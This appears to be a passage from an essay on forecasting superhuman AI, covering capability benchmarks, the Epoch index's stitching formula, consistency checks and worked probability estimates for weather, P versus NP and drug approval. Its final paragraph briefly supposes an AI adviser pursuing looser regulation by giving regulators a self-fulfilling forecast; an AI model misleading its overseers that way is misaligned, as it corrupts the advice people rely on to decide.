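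*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest measurements, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are informative while the models are below the graders' level, but the same tasks could not measure a model with much better judgement than METR's staff. Measurements at the top of the scale are also less reliable, because the times people would need for the longest tasks are estimates and increasingly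 depend on guesswork.

### Scales that don't refer to people

Elo ratings, which turn game results into numbers, can keep rising past human level because machines can play each other. A stronger engine is also a harder test for its rivals, so hard tests don't run out until most games end in draws. But ratings are relative, so they show how reliably a new program beats its predecessor, not whether it is more useful to people. They also require a contest with a clear result, which exists for hacking and defending a network but not for most science.

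The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to ordinary tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses it to place models on a single scale even when they have never taken the same tests. Anson Ho and colleagues described the method, called benchmark stitching, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

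σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A computer then searches for the values that best fit the whole table of known scores.

Shared test items connect the models, as an example with every slope equal to 1 shows. An old model scores 73% on test A and 27% on test B. Since σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(−1) is 0.27, the model is one unit above A and one unit below B, which makes B two units harder than A. A new model takes only test B and scores 73%, so it is one unit above B and two units above the old model. That puts it three units above A, where the formula predicts a score of 95%. Researchers can extend the scale through many generations of models by adding harder tests that overlap with the existing ones. Genewein and colleagues consider this a sound basis for extrapolating from mixed sets of models and tests.

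The formula has no term for human performance, so a model could in principle score far above any human. Measurement becomes difficult when the hardest items run out. The formula reaches 100% only at infinity, so if a model answered every question on every test correctly, any sufficiently high value of C would fit equally well. Small faults in the tests also start to matter. If 1% of an answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 99%, and the formula places it only 4.6 units above the test. A model that scored 98% would be 3.9 units above it, so the two would appear similar in ability even though one might be vastly better.

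New test questions usually come from people who know the answers, so human knowledge again limits what the tests can measure. Puzzles that a computer can make harder without limit, such as factoring ever larger numbers, avoid this problem but test a narrow skill. The index also gives each model a single score, which works well only if abilities rise together. If models improve faster at programming than at judgement, their scores depend on how many tests of each kind Epoch includes.

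As forecasters use it, the index is not fully independent of METR's scale either. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a doubling every four months would be a steady gain of 15 points a year. The same progress is exponential in hours and linear in index points, which is a practical example of Lewis's complaint.

### Questions nobody has answered

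Researchers can also test machines on problems that no person has solved, so the human score starts at zero. Epoch has assembled sets of these for its FrontierMath project, including one drawn from problems that Paul Erdős posed. The best problems have answers that a computer can check, such as an arrangement of points with a stated property, so the graders don't need to be as clever as the system.

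But "unsolved" is an imprecise measure of difficulty, since experts have tried for generations to solve some problems, while hardly anyone has been interested in others. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had actually found solutions that were already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that he marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution.

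The number of open problems solved also depends on how much computing power the developers spend and how many problems they try. OpenAI's hundreds of manuscripts in October 2026 came from about 4,000 questions. Nobody knows the highest possible score, either. If a system solves 40 of 100 open problems, the other 60 may be slightly harder, vastly harder or impossible. Open problems can therefore show that a machine has passed a particular point beyond human achievement, but they are a poor measure of how far past it the machine has gone. Testing every new model on the same list with the same resources would at least let forecasters rank the models.

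Researchers can check whether a system's answers are consistent with one another even when no one can check whether they are correct. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested the neural chess engine Leela Chess Zero this way in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). If a player has only one legal move, the engine's evaluation should be the same before and after it. In a position without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation either. Leela plays far better than any person, yet it rated some positions as good for one side and equivalent positions as bad for that same side.

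The researchers also applied the method to forecasts and legal decisions. GPT-4 predicted worse sports records for later years than for earlier ones, although a record can only improve. An AI judge refused a defendant bail but granted it after the researchers added a serious crime to his criminal record.

These consistency checks can prove that a forecaster has made an error, but not which answer is wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, the two add up to 120%, so at least one forecast is wrong by 10 points or more. Passing the check doesn't prove accuracy, since a forecaster who always said 50% would pass. In a 2024 paper, Paleka, Tramèr and colleagues found that language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Consistency is therefore a useful early signal of accuracy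 among today's models, though it might stop being one if developers trained models to pass the checks.

### Is human level a special point?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky have suggested that the gap between a dull person and a genius is tiny on the full scale of possible minds. If so, machines might approach human level for years and then pass through the whole human range almost at once. AI Impacts, a research group, tested this by collecting histories of how long machines took to go from beginner level to surpassing the best people.

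Machines took about half a century to cross the range of human ability in chess. In Go they took more than thirty years, from weak programs in the 1980s to the successors of AlphaGo in 2017. In recognising objects in photographs, they took only about three years to go from an untrained person's accuracy to a trained one's. The human range is therefore wide on some tasks and narrow on others, and a forecaster can't assume that machines will cross it quickly.

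Chess ratings give a rough picture of progress before and after programs reached the world champion's level. The program Mac Hack played at about 1,500 in 1967, and Deep Blue was at about Kasparov's level, say 2,850, in 1997, a gain of 45 points a year. Stockfish 18 is rated 3,692, which makes the gain since 1997 about 29 points a year. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because engine ratings come from games between engines and the many draws hold the numbers down. Still, the ratings show no sign of a barrier at the champion's level or of a leap beyond it. Chess took so long because a beginner and a champion are about 2,000 points apart, a range that takes 44 years to cross at 45 points a year.

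These histories are a good guide for tasks where a machine can practise against itself or get clear feedback on each attempt. In chess, for example, the rules stay the same after a program passes the human champion. Human level could matter more for systems that learn by imitating people, since they have no examples beyond that level to imitate. It could also matter for AI research, where a machine that does the work well would help to build its successor, something none of the programs in AI Impacts' histories did.

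People's behaviour can also change a trend. IBM retired Deep Blue after the match with Kasparov, and the organisers of the best-known image recognition contest ended it in 2017, two years after machines passed the usual human benchmark. Once a machine has won, funders and researchers often move on to other problems, so a score that levels off above human level may mean only that people stopped trying to improve it.

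## How should a forecaster combine these methods?

Lower bounds, limits, headroom and trends each answer part of a question about a superhuman mind, but none of them gives a probability by itself. A forecaster can combine them in five steps:

1. Decide whether the claim is about capability, conduct, method or cognitive character.
2. State the conditions: how capable the mind is, how much time it has, and what it may use.
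3. Work out the lower bound, look for a limit that rules the claim out, judge the headroom, and extend any trend that measures the right thing.
4. Set a probability, and keep some of it back for possibilities nobody has thought of.
5. Write down what would settle the claim, and when.

The methods in step 3 mostly concern capability. If a forecaster gives a machine a 60% chance of being able to prove a theorem, and an 80% chance that someone will ask it to and that it will try, the chance that it will prove the theorem is 48%. The 80% has to come from evidence about goals and incentives.

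Forecasts of what AI "could" do can also refer to different dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it changes society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

The three examples below apply the steps to claims about capability. Their probabilities are illustrations, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

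### Local weather sixty days ahead

The first claim is that a superintelligence could forecast one day's local weather 60 days ahead. Anyone can already do this for Cairo in July by predicting a dry day. In a better version of the claim, the superintelligence would give the chance of rain on each date in a city where it rains on 30% of days. Always forecasting 30% would give an average Brier score of 0.21, so the claim might require a score of at most 0.168, which is a fifth lower. The superintelligence may build any instruments, but it may not change the weather, because it might then make its own forecasts come true.

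Existing AI models set the lower bound, far below 60 days. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a model that usefully predicted large-scale pressure patterns for about nine days. Rain in one city is harder to predict.

Chaos is the main limit on long-range weather forecasts. If errors double every two days, extending a ten-day forecast to 60 days takes 25 doublings, so the starting measurements would have to be about 34 million times more precise. An error of half a degree would have to shrink to about 15 billionths of a degree, everywhere in the atmosphere. If errors grow even faster at small scales, as Lorenz argued, no level of precision would be enough.

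Tiny errors grow slowly in AI weather models, but this is a property of the models and doesn't show that the atmosphere itself is more predictable than this limit allows. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the slow growth to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. A version of the Pangu-Weather model that forecasts in 24-hour steps stays useful for 9.3 days. A version with one-hour steps takes in faster changes, and it stays useful for only two days because small errors grow rapidly in it, much as they do in physics-based models. But the researchers also think the success of AI models is a reason to revisit theories of predictability, so the limit is not completely secure.

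Slow patterns such as El Niño could improve the forecast slightly. If they raised the chance of rain to 40% in half of all years and lowered it to 20% in the rest, a forecaster who knew which kind of year it was would score 0.20 instead of 0.21, which is still far from 0.168. Weather services have gained only about one day of useful forecast per decade, and at that rate another 50 days would take five centuries.

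Suppose the forecaster gives a 5% chance that useful information about a single day's weather survives for 60 days, and a 20% chance that a superintelligence could extract it if it does. Multiplying these gives 1%, and adding 1% for methods nobody has thought of gives a 2% chance that a superintelligence could forecast a single day's weather 60 days ahead. A year of sealed daily forecasts for twenty distant cities would settle whether a particular machine can do it.

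### P versus NP within a year

The second claim is that a superintelligence could settle a named open problem in mathematics within a year. The claim has to name the problem, since some problems are open only because few people have tried them. One example is whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. To settle it, the machine must prove or disprove a formal statement that experts have vetted beforehand, and Lean's kernel must accept the proof. A proof that the standard axioms can't decide the question would also count.

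Suppose the machine barely meets the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, so it does the equivalent of 200,000 person-years of expert work in the year. If a hundred people have worked on the problem full-time since Stephen Cook posed it in 1971, they have put in about 5,500 person-years. The machine would do about 36 times as much work, and it wouldn't have to wait for experiments.

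No known limit rules out success. Computer scientists have shown that three broad families of proof technique can't settle the question, though one of these results assumes that certain codes are secure. A new technique outside these families might settle it. But there may be no proof, or the shortest one may be too long for any machine to find.

Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts after n failures as m/(n + m + 1). If each year since 1971 counts as one attempt, the chance of success next year is 1/57, or about 2%. If each person-year counts as one attempt, the chance is 200,000/205,501, or about 97%. Sarma and colleagues describe how Tom Davidson used a version of this rule to forecast AGI, and his results also depend on what counts as an attempt. Counting person-years makes more sense here because the machine does so much more work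 in a year than people do. But this method treats every person-year as another chance to succeed, and success may be impossible.

AI's results in mathematics improved steeply in 2026, from the Erdős problem in May to the Riemann hypothesis in November. Sarma and colleagues report a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so the more confident group now looks better, although a strict judge might ask how much of the proof was Claude's work and how much was Alpöge's.

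If the chance that a proof of manageable length exists is 85%, and the chance that the machine finds it within the year is 70%, the claim has a probability of about 60%.

### Drug approval in half the time

The third claim is that a superintelligence could halve the time from choosing a drug candidate to getting it approved. The claim should be about the typical successful drug, because a fast approval for one lucky drug would prove little. The leukaemia drug imatinib went from its first patient in 1998 to American approval in 2001 because it worked so well that fairly small trials were convincing.

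Suppose that such a drug takes ten years: two for planning and analysis, two for recruiting patients, five for treating and observing them, and one for official review. This split is invented for illustration. A fast mind might cut planning and analysis to about ten weeks and help the reviewers finish in six months. It might also choose better drugs. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter of the patients, which could cut recruiting to six months. The total would still be 6.2 years, because treating and observing patients would still take five.

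To get below five years, researchers would have to shorten the observation. They could run stages side by side, or use an early sign such as a falling level of virus in the blood instead of waiting to see who survives. A superintelligence could look for better early signs, but regulators would have to accept them. The forecaster might give the claim a 60% probability if regulators accept them and 15% if they don't. With a 40% chance of acceptance, the overall probability is 33%.

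This claim is also easy to score wrongly. Five years after a superintelligence arrived, any drug that had both started and been approved since then would have taken five years or less, even if the process had not become faster, because the slower ones would still be in trials. A fair test follows all the candidates that start in the same year, which takes more than ten years.

| Claim | Illustrative probability | Where the methods agree | What the forecaster has to judge |
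|---|---|---|---|
| Local weather 60 days ahead | 2% | Limits, headroom and trend all count against it | How secure the limit on forecasts is |
| P versus NP in a year | 60% | The lower bound and the trend favour it, and no known limit forbids it | Whether a proof of manageable length exists |
| Drug approval in half the time | 33% | Thinking would take far less time, but watching patients would not | What regulators will accept |

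### Possibilities nobody has listed

The extra 1% in the weather forecast was for methods nobody has thought of. Weather forecasting shows why a forecaster needs this reserve. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that skilful forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, yet AI models trained on about 40 years now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. The estimate assumed a method that searches the records for a day almost identical to today, so it doesn't apply to methods that learn general patterns.

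The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford calls such missing options "unconceived alternatives". In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it beat every rival they could think of, although a better theory that nobody had thought of fitted the same evidence. Charles Darwin, for instance, believed that all parts of the body shed tiny particles that gathered in the reproductive organs. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material.

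Critics answer that a large scientific community is less likely to miss an idea than one person. Stanford replies that modern funding and peer review make scientists more cautious about unusual ideas. Whoever is right about science, the problem is worse for a forecaster trying to list the methods of a superhuman mind, because that mind would be better than people at thinking of alternatives.

The usual Bayesian remedy for an incomplete list of hypotheses is to add a "catch-all", the hypothesis that none of the others is true. The catch-all needs a probability above zero. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) explains this as an application of Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving any empirical hypothesis a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because no later evidence could change it.

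The catch-all is hard to update. Suppose a machine suddenly does much better on a test, and a forecaster lists three explanations: more computing power, better training, and leaked answers. She gives each 30% and leaves 10% for the catch-all. Then she learns a fact that had only a 1% chance of being true under each listed explanation. If it also had a 1% chance under the catch-all, her probabilities stay the same. If it had a 20% chance, the catch-all rises to

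(0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 69%.

Nobody can say how likely a fact would be if the true explanation were one the forecaster hasn't listed. She can still compare the listed explanations with one another. *Thou shalt not take sides* (2015) points out that odds between two ideas can be worked out without the complete list that actual probabilities ideally require.

In *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded Bayesianism" for when someone thinks of a new hypothesis. The new hypothesis gets its probability from the catch-all, and the ratios between the old hypotheses stay the same. If the forecaster thinks of a fourth explanation and gives it 6 of the catch-all's 10 points, the first three stay at 30% each and 4% is left in the catch-all. She can then check the new explanation against evidence she already had.

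*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a similar rule for evidence that a person had not thought possible. This rule also preserves the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities that the evidence leaves intact. But if the evidence adds a new dimension to the person's picture of the world, the rule barely restricts what to believe next. A forecaster who learned that a machine had found a new force of nature would be in that position.

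Solomonoff's ideal predictor doesn't need a catch-all, because it starts with every computable hypothesis. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this as a formal solution to the problem of new hypotheses. A newly noticed hypothesis H gets the weight it should have had all along, 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is its length in bits. People can't calculate these weights, but they can give less weight to an explanation invented to fit the data the more complicated it is.

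None of this determines the size of the reserve, but a forecaster can get a rough figure from her own record. If 3 of her last 20 forecasts turned out as they did for a reason she had not listed, Laplace's rule gives 4/22, or about 18%, for the next one. She should then adjust for the subject. An unlisted method of forecasting rain would have to get around a physical limit, so 1% may be enough. Drug development may have many unlisted shortcuts, but also unlisted obstacles, so surprises could move the forecast in either direction.

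### One number or a range?

A forecaster might give a 50% probability both to heads on a coin already tossed ten thousand times and to a claim they hardly understand, even though the evidence behind the two forecasts is very different. In *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), the philosopher James Joyce argued that weak evidence can't justify a single number. On his view, a person's belief can be a set of probabilities, which a forecaster might report as a range.

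The P versus NP example shows how wide such a range can be. Suppose reasonable people put the chance that a manageable proof exists between 50% and 95%, and the chance that the machine would find it between 40% and 90%. The combined chance could then be anywhere from 20% to 86%.

Adam Elga objected in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that ranges give bad advice about bets. Imagine that someone offers you two bets on the P versus NP claim, one straight after the other:

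- **Bet A:** you lose $10 if the claim is true and win $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B:** you win $15 if the claim is true and lose $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets wins $5 whatever happens. Bet A is a bad bet if the probability is above 60%, and Bet B is a bad bet if it is below 40%. A person whose range runs from 20% to 86% could therefore see nothing wrong with refusing each bet, which would mean turning down a certain $5. Someone with a single probability would always want at least one of the bets. Defenders of ranges can answer that a sensible person would consider the bets together, but they then need a rule for decisions that arrive one at a time.

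Ranges are also difficult to score. A forecaster who always says "between 0% and 100%" is never wrong, but the forecast is useless. Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues showed in 2012 that no single-number score can reward honest ranges the way the Brier score rewards honest probabilities.

For most purposes, a forecaster should probably give both a single number and a range. The number can be used to check her record and to choose between actions. The range shows how far the number would move if she changed her assumptions within reason, and so where more research would help. Research on the length of proofs could greatly change the P versus NP forecast, while hardly any plausible assumption would raise the weather forecast above 10%.

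### Scenarios and their symptoms

In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised computer specialists to work out several credible scenarios and watch for their symptoms, rather than trust any extrapolated trend or "single grand projection". He didn't try to give probabilities for most of what he discussed. He admitted that scenarios don't cover every surprise, but hoped they would leave people more flexible than a bet on one vision of the future.

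His scenarios included a collapse in which computers stop working, a world where hardware stops improving and programmers patch old software forever, and the Singularity. He expected programming to become less like engineering and more like training, teaching or evolution as the Singularity approached. That symptom has appeared, since developers now train the most capable AI systems instead of writing out their rules, and have even removed Stockfish's handwritten formula.

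*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) lists symptoms of that outcome. Large software projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Buyers would then lose interest in faster hardware because nobody could use it properly, and manufacturers would slow down without having hit a physical barrier. Simple components such as data storage would be the last to stop improving.

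A symptom is useful only if it is much more likely in one scenario than in another. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the Singularity and a long stagnation are equally likely. If spectacular software failures have a 90% chance under stagnation and an 80% chance under the Singularity, seeing some should raise her probability of stagnation only from 50% to 53%. If falling demand for new chips has a 50% chance under stagnation and a 5% chance under the Singularity, seeing it should raise that probability from 50% to 91%.

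Vinge thought that broad experience, where available, was a better guide than scenarios. Researchers can learn which diets are dangerous by following thousands of people for decades, but not by studying a single life. Humanity has only one history, so forecasters can't compare many civilisations that built superhuman minds.

Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view of scenarios in their review of AGI forecasting. They advise planners to use forecasts to organise scenarios instead of arguing over exact probabilities. Military planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. They also recommend deciding in advance which observations should make planners reconsider, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects by itself or the automation of more than half of AI research.

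A probability alone may not help anyone choose what to do. A government told that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a new law would make that 10% or 30%. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the estimate would change under different investments or treaties. The drug example has this form, with 60% if regulators accept early signs and 15% if they don't.

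Supporters of detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* argue that when the intermediate steps are listed, critics have to name the one they doubt. Sceptics reply that a series of plausible steps can make an implausible story. Both are right. If each of eight steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only a 17% chance. It may still be worth preparing for, and a critic who rejects it should be able to name a step that deserves much less than 80%.

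### A horizon that moves

So far the forecaster has been an unaided human, but forecasters will have better and better AI to help them. Alexander Chislenko, who took part in Hanson's 1998 discussion, preferred "concept horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon's position depends on who is looking. In one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, Michael Lorrey argued that people whose intelligence grows will see further ahead as change speeds up, and so will always regard themselves as ordinary humans. "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future", he wrote. He added that some people alive in 1998 already could not understand the society of internet users.

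Foresight might not keep pace with change, though Lorrey assumed it would. Suppose forecasters can see ten years ahead at today's rate of progress. If AI lets them foresee three times as much change, but change comes ten times faster, they will see only three years ahead. They will have less time to prepare for the future, even though they will understand more about it than anyone before them.

Better tools also help only where the answer is knowable in principle. An AI adviser might greatly improve the estimate for P versus NP by finding a promising line of attack. It could do much less for a forecast of rain in 60 days, though it might show more clearly why nobody can predict rain that far ahead.

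### Trusting advice that nobody can score yet

AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-term questions by 2026, but a good record on next month's events may not carry over to the next thirty years. Sarma and colleagues stress that nobody has a record of correct AGI forecasts, because AGI has not arrived. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would reach human level, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. They also describe a tournament on threats to human survival in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed widely after months of discussion, so at least one group's skill had evidently failed to carry over to these questions.

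One partial remedy is to test an adviser on the past. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1990, have it forecast the following thirty years, and score the answers immediately. They would have to keep all later text out of the training data, and the test would cover only one stretch of history, but it would at least measure long-range judgement. Another partial remedy is to ask for early signs of a predicted change. An adviser who predicts a transformed economy in 2050 should be able to say what will look different next year, and people can score that prediction.

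People can also check the factual parts of the advice. For example, language models drafted most of the review by Sarma and colleagues, and its human authors found and corrected invented citations, outdated facts and overstated claims. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction, though they watched for blind spots that the models might share. It is much harder to notice that three models have all left out the same possibility than to discover that a cited paper doesn't exist.

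Suppose a forecaster gives the drug claim 33%, and an AI adviser with an excellent short-term record estimates 80% for reasons she can't fully follow. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that its judgement is reliable on such questions, and would otherwise keep her own estimate, she should move to about 61%. But that calculation assumes the adviser's goal is accuracy. Forecasts can change what they predict, as Moore's law did when chip makers began to treat it as a schedule. An adviser whose goal was looser regulation could tell regulators that faster approval was coming anyway, and if they believed it, the forecast might come true.
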